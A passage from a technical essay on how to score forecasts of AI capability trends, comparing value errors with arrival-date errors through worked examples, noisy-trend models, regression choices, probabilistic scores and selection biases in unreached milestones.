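The second row roughly matches the choice between the time-horizon trend that Kwa and colleagues measured in 2025 and the faster later estimates. When both extrapolations start from the correct level, the two scores rank them differently only if the horizon then doubles every 5.1 to 5.5 months. For methods whose doubling times differ by a month or so, this kind of reversal has little practical importance, and measurement error in the actual slope would exceed the range of slopes that produces it.

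If both forecasts start *s* doublings too high, both limits of the range are multiplied by *D*/(*D* − *s*). In the worked case, starting one doubling too high moves the range from 2.6–3.3 to 2.9–3.7 doublings a year. The shift shrinks as the milestone gets further away.

The pace ratio, the time allowed divided by the time taken, puts the tie between two forecasts at a third point. If the scorer counts a ratio of 2 and a ratio of one half as equally bad, the forecasts tie when the actual slope is the geometric mean of their slopes, the square root of *pq*, which always lies between the other two means. In the worked case, the fast forecast was off by a factor of 1.6 and the slow one by 1.67, so the fast one wins narrowly.

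The choice of a log scale also matters, because scoring in plain units penalizes steep forecasts far more than scoring in doublings does. If the quantity starts at 1, its actual value at month 40 is 1,024. In plain units, the slow forecast of 64 is 960 too low, and the fast forecast of 65,536 is 64,512 too high. A forecast of a positive quantity can be too high by any amount but too low by at most the actual value.

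### Averages over fast and slow trends

Scorers often test a method on several trends and average the errors. The value and date scores can then rank methods differently, even if every forecast has the correct slope and only its level is wrong. Suppose one trend doubles every 4 months, and method A's forecast is 2 doublings too low while method B's is correct. A second trend doubles every 24 months, and there A is correct and B is 1 doubling too low. Multiplying each value error by the trend's doubling time gives the date error. A's errors average 1 doubling, or 4 months, and B's average half a doubling, or 12 months, so B ranks first on value and A ranks first on date.

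| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast trend: value error | 2 doublings | 0 |
| Slow trend: value error | 0 | 1 doubling |
| **Mean value error** | **1 doubling** | **0.5 doublings** |
| Fast trend: date error | 8 months | 0 |
| Slow trend: date error | 0 | 24 months |
| **Mean date error** | **4 months** | **12 months** |

Method B has the lower mean value error and method A the lower mean date error. On each trend alone, the same method does better by both measures. The averages rank the methods differently because an error of one doubling on the slow trend equals as many months as an error of six doublings on the fast trend.

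A wide range of errors produces this reversal. If B is one doubling off on the slow trend, the two averages rank A and B differently whenever A is between one and six doublings off on the fast trend. By contrast, when two forecasts are lines from the same starting point, the scores rank them differently over less than half of the range between the lines, however far apart they are. A scorer who pools transistor counts with time horizons therefore has more reason to worry about the averaging than about the gap between the arithmetic and harmonic means.

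*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) lists, among an evaluator's choices, whether to summarise errors across all series or look at each forecast distance separately. For AI trends, a table with a row for each trend avoids having to combine errors across trends. If readers need a single number, the scorer can divide each date error by the actual wait, so that slow trends don't dominate merely because their waits are long. But this treats a one-month error on a ten-month wait as equal to a one-year error on a ten-year wait, which few planners would accept.

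### Forecast lines that cross

Two forecasts that are both too low can also swap ranks. Suppose a quantity doubles every 6 months. Forecast P starts at the right level but doubles only every 12 months. Forecast Q starts 2 doublings too low and doubles every 8 months. The forecast lines cross at month 48, when both are 4 doublings above the true starting level.

| Milestone (doublings above the start) | Actual arrival | Value error of P | Value error of Q | Date error of P | Date error of Q |
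|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | month 18 | −1.5 | −2.75 | 18 months late | 22 months late |
| 6 | month 36 | −3 | −3.5 | 36 months late | 28 months late |
| 10 | month 60 | −5 | −4.5 | 60 months late | 36 months late |

P wins on both scores for the nearest milestone, and Q wins on both for the furthest. For the middle milestone, P wins on value and Q wins on date, because the value score compares the lines at month 36, before they cross, while the date score compares when they reach the milestone, at months 64 and 72, after they cross.

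The two forecasts cross at month 48, at a level of 4 doublings, which the quantity reaches at month 24. The scores disagree for every milestone that the quantity reaches between those two months. The disagreement lasts as long as the forecasts are late in reaching 4 doublings, so it lasts longer when the forecasts are worse.

Crossing also changes the ranking within a single score, since P beats Q on value at month 18 but loses at month 60. Fosten and Gutknecht (2020), in *Horizon confidence sets*, present a statistical procedure for comparing models at different forecast distances. They point out that existing tests discard a model at every distance if it loses overall. In forecasting AI progress, such a test could discard the method that is best five years ahead because that method measures the present level badly.

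The two scores also rank methods differently on data that do not form a rising trend. Granger and Jeon (2003), in *Comparing forecasts of inflation using time distance*, compared four models of US inflation. A simple model that predicts inflation from its own latest value had the lowest mean squared error. But it did much worse on the horizontal gap than models with a leading indicator (a series that tends to move before inflation does).

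Wildi (2026), in *Forecasting on the Accuracy-Timeliness Frontier*, describes a mechanism that may explain such results. In his example, each value of a series is a sum of recent random shocks, with older shocks counting less. The five-step-ahead forecast with the smallest squared error correlates most strongly (0.86) with the current value of the series rather than the value five steps later. It therefore tends to move with the series instead of ahead of it. Wildi derives alternative forecasts that give up some accuracy for a longer lead. His formulas are for series that fluctuate around a fixed level, so they don't apply directly to a trend that keeps rising.

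### One area, sliced two ways

Each point on the log chart represents a date and a level, so it corresponds to the yes-or-no question of whether the quantity will have reached that level by that date. The forecast is wrong on that question exactly when the point lies between the forecast curve and the actual curve.

Draw a rectangle on the chart and consider all the wrong points inside it. On any one date they form a vertical segment, whose length is the value error on that date, cut off where it leaves the rectangle. At any one level they form a horizontal segment, whose length is the arrival-date error for that level, with the same cut-off. Adding up the vertical segments over all dates gives the area of the wrong points, and so does adding up the horizontal segments over all levels, because it is the same set of points. If no segment leaves the rectangle,

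∫ |*F*(*t*) − *A*(*t*)| d*t* = ∫ |*T*<sub>F</sub>(*L*) − *T*<sub>A</sub>(*L*)| d*L*

The proof requires only that neither curve falls, so it also covers frontiers that rise in jumps and curves that cross. De Angelis and Gray (2021) explain the corresponding identity for probability curves in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs*.

The two scores can therefore disagree only because scorers take different slices or weight them differently. In the worked case with the 4-month doubling time, adding up value errors over the first 40 months covers a different region from adding up date errors over the first 10 doublings. The areas are measured in doubling-months, where one doubling-month is an error of one doubling lasting one month.

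| Region of the chart | Forecast doubling every 2.5 months | Forecast doubling every 6.67 months |
|---|---|---|
| Before month 40 and below 10 doublings | 75 | 80 |
| Before month 40 but above 10 doublings | 45 | 0 |
| After month 40 but below 10 doublings | 0 | 53 |
| **Counted by the value scorer (first and second rows)** | **120** | **80** |
| **Counted by the date scorer (first and third rows)** | **75** | **133** |

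Within the region that both scorers count, up to month 40 and 10 doublings, the fast forecast is slightly better. The value scorer also counts the fast forecast's errors above 10 doublings, levels that the quantity had not reached by month 40, so the fast forecast loses on value. The date scorer instead counts the slow forecast's errors after month 40, when the quantity had already reached the milestone, which widens the fast forecast's lead on date. If both scorers counted only the shared region, they would agree, and among lines that start from the correct level, the one with the better pace ratio would win.

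The same reasoning explains the reversal with methods A and B. On the fast trend, A is 2 doublings too low over 24 months, a total error of 48 doubling-months. The trend climbs 6 doublings in that time and A is 8 months late for each, which also gives 48. B's error on the slow trend is 24 by either calculation. The earlier average counted one date error per trend, although the fast trend passed six milestones and the slow trend passed one. If the scorer averages over all seven milestones, B scores better on dates as well as on value, with a mean date error of 3.4 months against A's 6.9.

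The right average depends on how the forecasts will be used. Averaging over milestones suits someone who has to respond to every doubling, but a ministry that has to write one rule for each trend should weight the trends equally.

The equality holds only for plain sums of error sizes. Many forecasters square the errors first, which gives large gaps extra weight, and the large vertical gaps may not occur where the large horizontal ones do. The largest vertical gap and the largest horizontal gap do not match either, and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) treats them as separately named distances between two probability curves. It also describes the Skorokhod distance, which combines both kinds of error by stretching or shifting one curve in time and then taking the larger of the biggest time shift and the biggest remaining gap in value. To apply it to an AI trend, a scorer would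 first have to decide how many months count as much as one doubling, which is the same choice that separates the two scores.

### The decisions each score serves

Value error suits decisions with a fixed date, such as when a company chooses safeguards this autumn for next year's systems. If the forecast for next year is two doublings too low, the safeguards are too weak by that much, and it hardly helps the company that the forecast would have been right eight months earlier. The scorer can also calculate value error as soon as the date arrives and compare it directly with the measurement uncertainty, and it doesn't grow without limit when a forecast flattens.

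The main objection is that value error depends on the scale. A scorer who counts in doublings assumes that every doubling matters equally, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a tenfold rise in time horizon is much harder for AI systems in one part of METR's range than in another. Rescaling the axis to reflect difficulty would change the value errors and could change the ranking. Defenders of value error can reply that a company with one date and a known measure can choose the scale that fits its costs. This reply is weaker for a public scoreboard because its readers have different costs.

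Date error for a single milestone doesn't depend on the chart's scale, because the frontier first reaches an 8-hour time horizon on the same day whether the scale is logarithmic, linear or in units of difficulty. Months are also comparable across trends, whereas a doubling of transistor counts is a different achievement from a doubling of time horizons. A ministry that needs three years to bring in a rule uses the forecast to find out how many months of warning it will have.

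In the worked case, the milestone arrives at month 40. The fast forecast puts it at month 25, so a ministry that trusted it would start at once and have its rule at month 36, four months before it was needed. The slow forecast puts the milestone at month 66.7, so a ministry that trusted it would wait until month 30.7 to start and have its rule 26.7 months too late. The fast forecast would have served the ministry better, and it has the better date score, but the slow forecast has the better value score. A real ministry would revise its forecast along the way, which would reduce the delay.

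The scale matters again, however, when a scorer averages over several milestones, because someone has to choose their spacing. Milestones at 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours give equal weight to each doubling, while milestones at 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours give more weight to the later part of the rise. A date score also doesn't measure how far off a forecast is on a date fixed by a company, unless someone converts the score back into a value.

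Both scores, as used so far, treat errors in the two directions as equally harmful, which is true of few decisions. If weak safeguards cost the company more than 1.5 times as much per doubling as excessive ones, the fast forecast is better for it in the worked case, even though the slow one has the smaller value error. An investor who loses more than 1.8 times as much for each month a forecast is early as for each month it is late should prefer the slow forecast, although the date score ranks it second. The relative harm of errors in the two directions can therefore matter more than whether the score measures value or date.

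Ehm and colleagues analyse unequal penalties of this kind. A score that penalises forecasts that are too low three times as heavily as forecasts that are too high rewards forecasters for reporting the level that they think has a 75% chance of not being exceeded. Forecasters need to know this in advance, since someone who reports a middle estimate will score badly even if the forecast is sound. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends telling forecasters the score beforehand, and fixing it before anyone inspects the data so that nobody can pick the score that favours a preferred method. It adds that if the decision-maker knows how harmful different errors are, the score should reflect this. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) warns that the common practice of averaging errors can badly mislead unless the score fits the forecasting task.

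*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares ways to forecast the test scores of 19 language models so that users can choose among them. At monthly resolution, persistence, which carries the latest observed score forward, had a smaller average error than the historical mean but led to worse choices of model. Much of its gain in accuracy came from removing errors that were the same for all 19 models, and such errors cannot affect which model looks best. Both methods forecast values, so this mismatch between accuracy and usefulness did not involve arrival dates.

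Ehm and colleagues propose a chart called a Murphy diagram for scorers who don't know what decisions their readers face. They show that any consistent score for the median is a weighted sum of scores for yes-or-no decisions, each of which depends on whether the outcome will exceed some threshold. The diagram plots how well each forecast did at every threshold, so readers can look up the threshold that matters to them. Ehm and colleagues use it, for instance, to compare forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm.

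A version for trend forecasts would need two axes, date and level, because readers care about different dates and different levels. In the worked case, a reader who needed to know whether the quantity would climb 10 doublings by month 30 would have done better with the slow forecast, which correctly implied that it would not. For month 50, the fast forecast would have been better, because the quantity had passed that level ten months earlier and the slow forecast still put the crossing more than a year away.

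## Arrival dates when the trend is noisy or its slope uncertain

The worked examples so far use smooth trends, on which a forecaster with the right starting level and slope makes no error. Real quantities move irregularly, so even a forecaster who knows the slope exactly will miss dates, and one who estimates it from a few years of data will usually miss by more.

### A trend that wanders

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far trend forecasts of technology costs tend to miss. They model each cost as a random walk with drift:

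log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

In a random walk with drift, the drift is the slope of the trend, which is negative when costs fall. The usual alternative is a straight line with random scatter around it, where a bad year has no effect on later years. In a random walk, every shock shifts the level from which later progress starts, so the forecaster extends the trend from the latest observation instead of from a fitted line. Farmer and Lafond report that this is more accurate on average, especially for near dates.

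Farmer and Lafond (2016) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to polyester fibre and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. For each technology they ran a rolling-origin backtest, estimating the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecasting every later year up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The selection used hindsight, because a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which costs would keep falling. The results are therefore weak evidence about trends that fail, such as the cost of nuclear electricity, which rose.

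If the forecaster estimates the drift from *n* yearly changes, the model implies that the average squared error τ years ahead is proportional to

τ + τ²/*n*

The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast origin, and the τ²/*n* term comes from error in the estimated drift. With *n* = 5, the two terms are equal five years ahead, but twenty years ahead the drift term is four times as large as the shock term.

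The errors grew with forecast distance roughly as the formula predicts, but their average square was about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next year. A carry-over strength of 0.63 fitted all 20 forecast distances well, but they chose that value to match these errors, and averaging estimates from the individual series gave only 0.25. The errors shrank as *n* rose from 4 to 16, by about as much as a stable drift implies. At distances beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few of the series are long enough to test this.

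A different method might not have helped much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this kind of forecast with one based on Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' errors had the same sign and a similar size.

Farmer and Lafond scored errors in value, and dividing these by the slope converts them into errors in time. The table applies the formula above, without carry-over, to the drift and volatility they report for three technologies. Volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. A halving of cost counts as one doubling.

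| Technology | Slope (doublings a year) | Volatility (doublings) | Typical value error 10 years ahead | The same error in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.72 | 0.35 | 1.9 doublings | 2.6 years |
| Solar modules | 0.14 | 0.22 | 1.2 doublings | 8.2 years |
| DNA sequencing | 1.21 | 1.20 | 6.6 doublings | 5.4 years |

Solar modules have the smallest value error and the largest timing error. DNA sequencing improved fastest, but its timing error is twice that of transistors because its volatility is larger relative to its slope. A steeper trend therefore makes dates easier to forecast only if volatility rises less than proportionally with slope. Across the 53 technologies, volatility rose nearly in proportion to the rate of improvement, and a straight line relating the two explained 87% of the variation.

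### The spread of arrival dates

If small independent shocks arrive continuously instead of once a year, the arrival time has an exact distribution. Let *b* be the slope, σ the volatility, and *D* the number of doublings to the milestone. The time until the quantity first reaches the milestone then follows the inverse Gaussian distribution, with

mean = *D*/*b*

variance = *D*·σ²/*b*³

The mean wait is the same as on a smooth trend, *D*/*b*. Its standard deviation is the spread in value after that wait, σ√(*D*/*b*), divided by the slope. Dividing by the slope therefore converts a spread of values into a spread of dates, just as it converts a value error into a timing error.

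Suppose two trends each have a volatility of 0.8 doublings, between the figures for transistors and DNA sequencing, and each has a milestone with an expected wait of two years. One climbs 3 doublings a year and the other half a doubling a year.

| | Fast trend | Slow trend |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (doublings a year) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Distance to the milestone | 6 doublings | 1 doubling |
| Standard deviation of the value after two years | 1.13 doublings | 1.13 doublings |
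| Mean arrival | month 24 | month 24 |
| Standard deviation of the arrival date | 0.38 years (4.5 months) | 2.26 years (27 months) |
| Median arrival | month 23.6 | month 15 |
| Range that contains 80% of arrivals | months 19 to 30 | months 5 to 54 |

The two trends are equally hard to forecast by value, but the arrival date is six times as uncertain on the slow one. This probably overstates the difference, because it assumes that both trends are equally volatile. With volatilities from Farmer and Lafond's straight-line fit, the standard deviation of the arrival date would be about 13 months for the fast trend and 14 for the slow one. With volatilities from a curve they also fitted, it would be 7 and 12 months. Both calculations extrapolate beyond their data, because none of their 53 technologies improved by more than about 1.2 doublings a year.

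On the slow trend, the mean arrival date is nine months later than the median because a few very late arrivals pull it up. A forecaster who names month 24 has the correct mean, but the quantity reaches the milestone before then about two times in three. The best single date is the mean if the scorer squares date errors and the median if the scorer uses absolute errors. *Assessing Point Forecast Accuracy by Stochastic Error Distance* (Diebold and Shin, 2016) argues for absolute errors. It measures accuracy by the area between the distribution of a forecaster's errors and the distribution of a perfect forecaster's errors, which are all zero, and proves that this area equals the average absolute error. By that standard, the best forecast for the slow trend is the median, month 15.

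Reaching a level for the first time also differs from being above it on a given date. At month 24 the slow quantity has a 50% chance of being above the milestone but a 68% chance of having reached it at some point, because it may have passed the milestone and fallen back. Farmer and Lafond calculate the chance that solar modules will be cheaper than a competing technology that costs a third as much in 2013 and does not improve on average. That chance reaches 50% around 2024, however noisy the competitor's cost is, but it is the chance of being cheaper in that particular year. Solar modules would probably first undercut the competitor somewhat sooner, and more noise would make that first date earlier.

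The uncertainty is smaller relative to the wait for more distant milestones, because good and bad shocks partly cancel. On the slow trend, the standard deviation is 113% of the expected wait for the milestone one doubling away, but 40% for one 8 doublings away (6.4 years on an expected wait of 16 years). The relative uncertainty shrinks this way only if the forecaster knows the slope.

### When the slope is uncertain

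A forecaster calculates the arrival time by dividing the remaining distance by the estimated slope. Suppose the forecasters of both trends estimate the slope from five yearly changes, and both happen to get it right. Each estimate has a standard error of σ/√5, or 0.36 doublings a year. The fast slope is more than eight standard errors above zero, but the slow one is only 1.4 above.

For the fast trend, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 2.3 to 3.7 doublings a year, which puts the milestone between months 19 and 31. For the slow trend, the interval runs from −0.2 to 1.2, which puts the earliest date at month 10 but sets no latest date, because the quantity never reaches the milestone if the slope is zero or negative.

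Fieller's theorem extends this reasoning to any ratio of two normally distributed estimates, so it can also allow for uncertainty about the current level. The interval contains every date for which the data are consistent with the trend line being at the milestone. It has two finite ends only if the estimated slope differs significantly from zero. Otherwise it has no upper end, or it covers all dates. Fox (1991), in *Interval Estimation in Calibration Models*, applies the theorem to reading an input off a fitted line. In an example using gasoline yield data, the estimated distillation temperature is 174, with a 95% interval from 133 to 212, and the true value was 190.

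An interval with no upper end is correct for the slow trend, because five years of data do not rule out stagnation. More data can give the interval an upper end. With the drift and volatility that Farmer and Lafond report for solar modules, five yearly changes would give no latest date for the next halving of cost. With the 33 yearly changes they had, the interval runs from about 5 to 14 years away, if drift error is the only uncertainty and shocks do not carry over from one year to the next.

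The average forecast date does not exist if the forecaster's uncertainty about the slope follows a normal distribution, because some probability always lies on slopes close to zero, where the dates are extremely distant. In *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*, Parker, Vining and colleagues discuss E. J. Williams's related 1969 argument that one divided by an estimated slope has infinite variance. They reply that this does not matter in practice when the slope is a hundred standard errors from zero, as it is for a good measuring instrument.

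In one set of their simulations, the data were less precise and the slope was only four standard errors from zero. The widths of the prediction intervals then had a variance of up to about 10,000, compared with at most about 1.4 for a method that does not divide by the slope. This problem is less of a risk for the time-horizon trend that Kwa and colleagues fitted in 2025. Their interval for the doubling time corresponds to 1.5 to 2.2 doublings a year, which puts the slope about ten standard errors from zero. The missing average therefore matters little in practice for that trend, as long as it stays straight.

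Medians and other quantiles avoid the problem. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. It depends only on the order of the outcomes, so "never" can be ranked last. In the slow case, uncertainty about the slope alone gives an 8% chance that the quantity never reaches the milestone. The mean wait is therefore infinite, but the median is two years and the 90% quantile is about 24 years. Because a lower slope always means a later date, the 10% quantile of the slope also gives the 90% quantile of the arrival date.

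### Regressing value on time or time on value

Forecasters usually regress the logarithm of the value on the date and then find when the line reaches the milestone. They could instead regress the date on the logarithm of the value, which gives a date without dividing by an estimated slope. Statisticians have argued about the same choice in calibration, which means estimating a quantity from an instrument's reading. Some call the first procedure "inverse regression" and others the second, so the names value-on-time and time-on-value regression are clearer.

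With the same data, the two regressions give different dates. Let *R*² be the share of the variance that the straight line explains. Time-on-value regression puts a milestone exactly *R*² times as far from the average date in the data as value-on-time regression does. Suppose *R*² is 0.87, the figure for the exponential trend in *Think Fast*, and the average release date is the start of 2023. If value-on-time regression puts a milestone at the start of 2030, seven years after the average, time-on-value regression puts it 11 months earlier.

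R. G. Krutchkoff started the dispute in 1967 with simulations in which the counterpart of time-on-value regression always had the smaller average squared error. Williams objected that average squared error was the wrong measure, because the rival method's is infinite in theory however well the method works in practice. *On the Choice of Regression in Linear Calibration* (1970) derives the errors mathematically and concludes that Krutchkoff's result holds only for small samples, and that the advantage shrinks with several readings of the unknown quantity. According to Parker and colleagues, Berkson and Halperin showed that in large samples Krutchkoff's method is better only near the average of the calibration data.

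Later work has supported both sides. Centner, Massart and de Jong (1998), in *Inverse calibration predicts better than classical calibration*, find that Krutchkoff's method gives more reliable predictions in chemical analysis, and that its advantage grows as measurements become less precise. *Linear Calibration with Elliptical Errors* cites a 1994 proof by Kubokawa and Robert that the traditional method is inadmissible under squared error, meaning that some other method, not necessarily Krutchkoff's, never does worse and sometimes does better. For calibration with several measurements at once, *Exact Mean Squared Error Comparisons of the Inverse and Classical Estimators* proves that neither method is always better. In 1991 Fox considered the early controversy largely resolved, but Jensen and Ramirez (2013) still called the debate unresolved.

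The case for value-on-time regression is stronger for distant milestones, because Berkson and Halperin's result favours that method far from the average date in the data, and a milestone several years ahead is far from that average. Parker and colleagues also show that the two methods are biased in opposite directions. For a future milestone, time-on-value regression tends to give dates that are too early, and value-on-time regression gives dates that are slightly too late. Repeated measurements reduce only the bias of value-on-time regression.

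Both regressions assume independent scatter around a line. If the quantity follows a random walk, Farmer and Lafond's method is more suitable. It estimates the drift from only the first and last observations and extrapolates from the last one, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose between the two regressions.

### Noisy scores and early crossings

Unlike a shock, a measurement error changes the recorded score but not the underlying quantity. Because the frontier is the highest score so far, it favors systems whose measurement errors happened to raise their scores. A system slightly below a milestone may score above it by luck, making the recorded arrival earlier than the true one.

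Suppose a developer releases a system every month, each exactly on the underlying trend, and a tester measures each one with an independent error whose standard deviation is half a doubling. On the trend that climbs 3 doublings a year, the frontier crosses the milestone half a month early on average. On the trend that climbs half a doubling a year, the median crossing is 14 months early. Half a doubling is two months of progress on the fast trend but twelve on the slow one, so on the slow trend, many more systems are close enough to the milestone for measurement error to push them past it. Testing more systems also makes an early crossing more likely.

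A forecaster who predicted the slow trend perfectly would appear to be 14 months too late. The bias is smaller if the forecaster fitted the trend to earlier record scores, because luck inflated those too. A scorer can reduce the bias by retesting the system that crossed the milestone, or by using the date when a line fitted to all the systems crosses the milestone.

METR's measurement errors are larger than those in this example. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. But METR tests systems on largely the same tasks, so part of the error is common to all the systems and does not favor some over others. The early-crossing bias in METR's data is therefore probably smaller than the width of its intervals suggests.

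### Arrival dates between releases

Because releases come at intervals, milestones tend to arrive later than they would on a smooth trend. Suppose the trend doubles every 4 months, but a new system comes out only every 6 months, on the trend. Each release then raises the frontier by 1.5 doublings, for example from 3 hours to 8.5 hours. The milestones of 4, 6 and 8 hours all arrive on the same day. A smooth forecast that is right on every release date puts them 4.3, 2 and 0.3 months too early. Averaged over all levels, its dates are 3 months too early.

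Small differences in value can also cause large differences in date. If the new system had scored 7.9 hours instead of 8.5, only a tenth of a doubling lower, the value error on the release date would hardly have changed, but the 8-hour milestone would not have been reached until the next release, six months later. A single milestone is therefore an unreliable test when releases are rare. Adding milestones between 3 and 8.5 hours makes the average date error less sensitive to where one threshold lies, but the arrival dates of these milestones all still depend on the same release.

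### Scoring probabilities instead of single dates

With so much uncertainty, a forecaster can give probabilities instead of one date. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares such a forecast with the outcome. For a milestone, let *P*(*t*) be the forecast probability that the frontier has reached it by time *t*, and let *O*(*t*) be 0 before the actual arrival and 1 afterwards. The score is

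CRPS = ∫ (*P*(*t*) − *O*(*t*))² d*t*

A lower score is better. If the forecaster names a single date with certainty, *P* jumps from 0 to 1 on that date, and the CRPS equals the absolute arrival-date error. If the forecaster spreads the probability over a range of dates, the penalty is smaller at each moment but lasts longer. To score a forecast of the value at a fixed date, the scorer adds up the squared probability errors over levels instead of times, so the score is in doublings instead of years. Diebold and Shin note that the CRPS is closely related to a squared version of their measure, although they use theirs only for single-value forecasts.

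On a frontier, both scores use the same probabilities. The frontier never falls, so it is at or above a level on a given date exactly when it has reached that level by then. Let *q*(*t*, *L*) be the forecast probability of this, and let *o*(*t*, *L*) be 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. For the same range of dates and levels,

∫ CRPS of the value at *t* d*t* = ∬ (*q* − *o*)² d*L* d*t* = ∫ CRPS of the date for *L* d*L*

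A small grid shows the same equality. Suppose the frontier reaches one doubling above its start in the first year and two doublings in the third, but has not reached three by the end of that year. Each cell gives the forecast probability that the frontier has reached the level by the end of the year, with the squared error in brackets.

| Level above the start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total for the level |
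|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 0.7 (0.09) | 0.9 (0.01) | 1.0 (0) | 0.10 |
| 2 doublings | 0.3 (0.09) | 0.6 (0.36) | 0.8 (0.04) | 0.49 |
| 3 doublings | 0.1 (0.01) | 0.3 (0.09) | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.35 |
| **Total for the year** | **0.19** | **0.46** | **0.29** | **0.94** |

Scoring values means adding up the columns and scoring dates means adding up the rows, so both totals are 0.94. If every forecast probability is 0 or 1, the equality reduces to the equal-area argument for single forecast lines. Squaring preserves the equality because it applies to the probability error at each point, not to the length of a whole gap.

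As with single forecast lines, the totals match only if both scorers stop at the same level and the same date. A date score may need a last date anyway. In the slow case with an uncertain slope, the forecaster gives an 8% chance that the quantity never reaches the milestone. If the quantity does reach it, every later year adds 0.08², or about 0.006 years, to the CRPS. Without a last date, the score would be infinite even for a reasonable forecast.

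The equality also holds only if the probabilities are for the frontier rather than the latest measurement. At month 24 on the slow trend, the probability is 68% for the frontier and 50% for the latest measurement. A forecaster who used the 50% figure for values and the 68% figure for dates would get two different totals, even though both figures come from the same view of the trend.

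## Unreached milestones and measures that change

A scorer can calculate a value error for any date with a measurement, but an arrival-date error is censored until the quantity reaches the milestone. Excluding unreached milestones biases the score in one direction, and excluding forecasts whose dates haven't come yet biases it in the other.

### Two opposite selection effects

Suppose a forecaster predicts that three milestones will arrive in month 12, three in month 24 and three in month 36. In each group of three, one actually arrives in month 12, one in month 24 and one in month 36. The table gives the arrival-date errors in months, with positive numbers where the predicted date was later than the actual date.

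| | Arrives in month 12 | Arrives in month 24 | Arrives in month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for month 12 | 0 | −12 | −24 |
| Forecast for month 24 | +12 | 0 | −12 |
| Forecast for month 36 | +24 | +12 | 0 |

The errors average zero over all nine milestones. A scorer who counts only the milestones reached by month 30 includes only the first two columns, whose errors average +6 months. Leaving out the three slowest milestones makes the forecaster seem to expect progress too late.

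Another scorer counts only the forecasts already due, in the top two rows. Their errors average −6 months once all six milestones have arrived, so the same forecaster seems to expect progress too early. The same bias affects anyone who collects only predictions whose dates have passed, because people who named later dates are not yet included.

Counting only forecasts that are due and whose milestones have been reached removes the bias in this example, but it also removes the largest errors, so the average size of the error falls from 10.7 months to 6.

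The forecasts in the table carry no information about which milestones arrive first. As forecasts become more skilful, they lie closer to the diagonal, where the errors are zero, and both biases shrink.

Backtests have the same problem near the end of their data. A milestone six doublings above the frontier at a late forecast origin is scored only if the frontier reached it in the little time left. Forecasts from late origins are therefore scored mainly on periods of fast progress, which makes a method that is right on average look too slow.

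### How a narrow window flatters a constant guess

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six language models to predict the month in which specific scientific advances would become public. All the advances had in fact appeared between January 2024 and March 2026, and the main results cover those that appeared after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The score for a forecast that is *d* months off, in either direction, is

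date score = exp(−0.1·*d*)

The right month scores 1, an error of 10 months scores 0.37 and an error of two years scores 0.09.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored a constant guess that gives every advance the average date of the advances being scored. This guess beat all six models. The last column of the table, calculated separately, shows what a guess in the middle of the window would score if the advances were spread evenly over it.

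| Model | Months of advances scored | Model's date score | Constant guess | Middle of an evenly filled window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 0.270 | 0.857 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 | 0.270 | 0.733 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 | 0.328 | 0.650 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS | 21 | 0.336 | 0.637 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 0.178 | 0.578 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 | 27 | 0.500 | 0.578 | 0.55 |

The constant guess's score is due almost entirely to the width of the window. The advances span seven months, so a guess in the middle can't be more than three months off. But choosing that guess required knowing that every advance on the list would appear by March 2026, information that was unavailable to the models or anyone else forecasting in August 2025.

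The median forecast was too late for all six models, by between 4 months (Llama 3.3) and 26 months (GPT-4o). Wu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models systematically expect progress too late. Selection would produce the same pattern, because the list includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. If a model predicted 2028 for a hundred advances and was right about most of them, it would be scored only on the few that had happened by then. GPT-5.4's forecasts could also be years too late but at most about six months too early, unless it named a date before its own cutoff.

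Two further results seem to support a real bias, but neither is conclusive. On a sample of 100 AI-related events, people had a date score of 0.65, while GPT-4o, given the same background material, had 0.54. However, the people answered after many of the events had happened, and knowing the current date may have steered them away from distant guesses. Wu and colleagues also asked some questions about the future. For one, models had to predict when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer, would reach 83%, up from 79.6% in April 2026. It reached 83% in May, earlier than any model had predicted. The answer was unknown when they asked the question, but the first open questions that anyone can grade are those whose milestones arrive early.

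### Scoring a milestone before it arrives

Suppose a forecaster expects a quantity to double every 4 months, but it doubles every 6. At month 24, the forecast is 6 doublings and the quantity has doubled 4 times, so the value error is +2 doublings. Date errors can be calculated only for the first 4 doublings, because the quantity has not yet reached the fifth and sixth.

| Milestone | Forecast arrival | What the scorer knows in month 24 | Error in the end |
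|---|---|---|---|
| 4 doublings | month 16 | 8 months too early | 8 months too early |
| 5 doublings | month 20 | at least 4 months too early | 10 months too early |
| 6 doublings | month 24 | too early | 12 months too early |
| 8 doublings | month 32 | less than 8 months too late, if late at all | 16 months too early |

The simplest remedy is to report how overdue a forecast is, which gives a lower bound on its error, such as the 4 months for the milestone of 5 doublings. The bound assumes only that someone would have noticed if the quantity had reached the milestone. It is little help with forecasts that are not yet due, and averaging it with the errors for milestones already reached understates how early the forecasts were. In this example, the error will be more than twice the bound by the time the milestone is reached.

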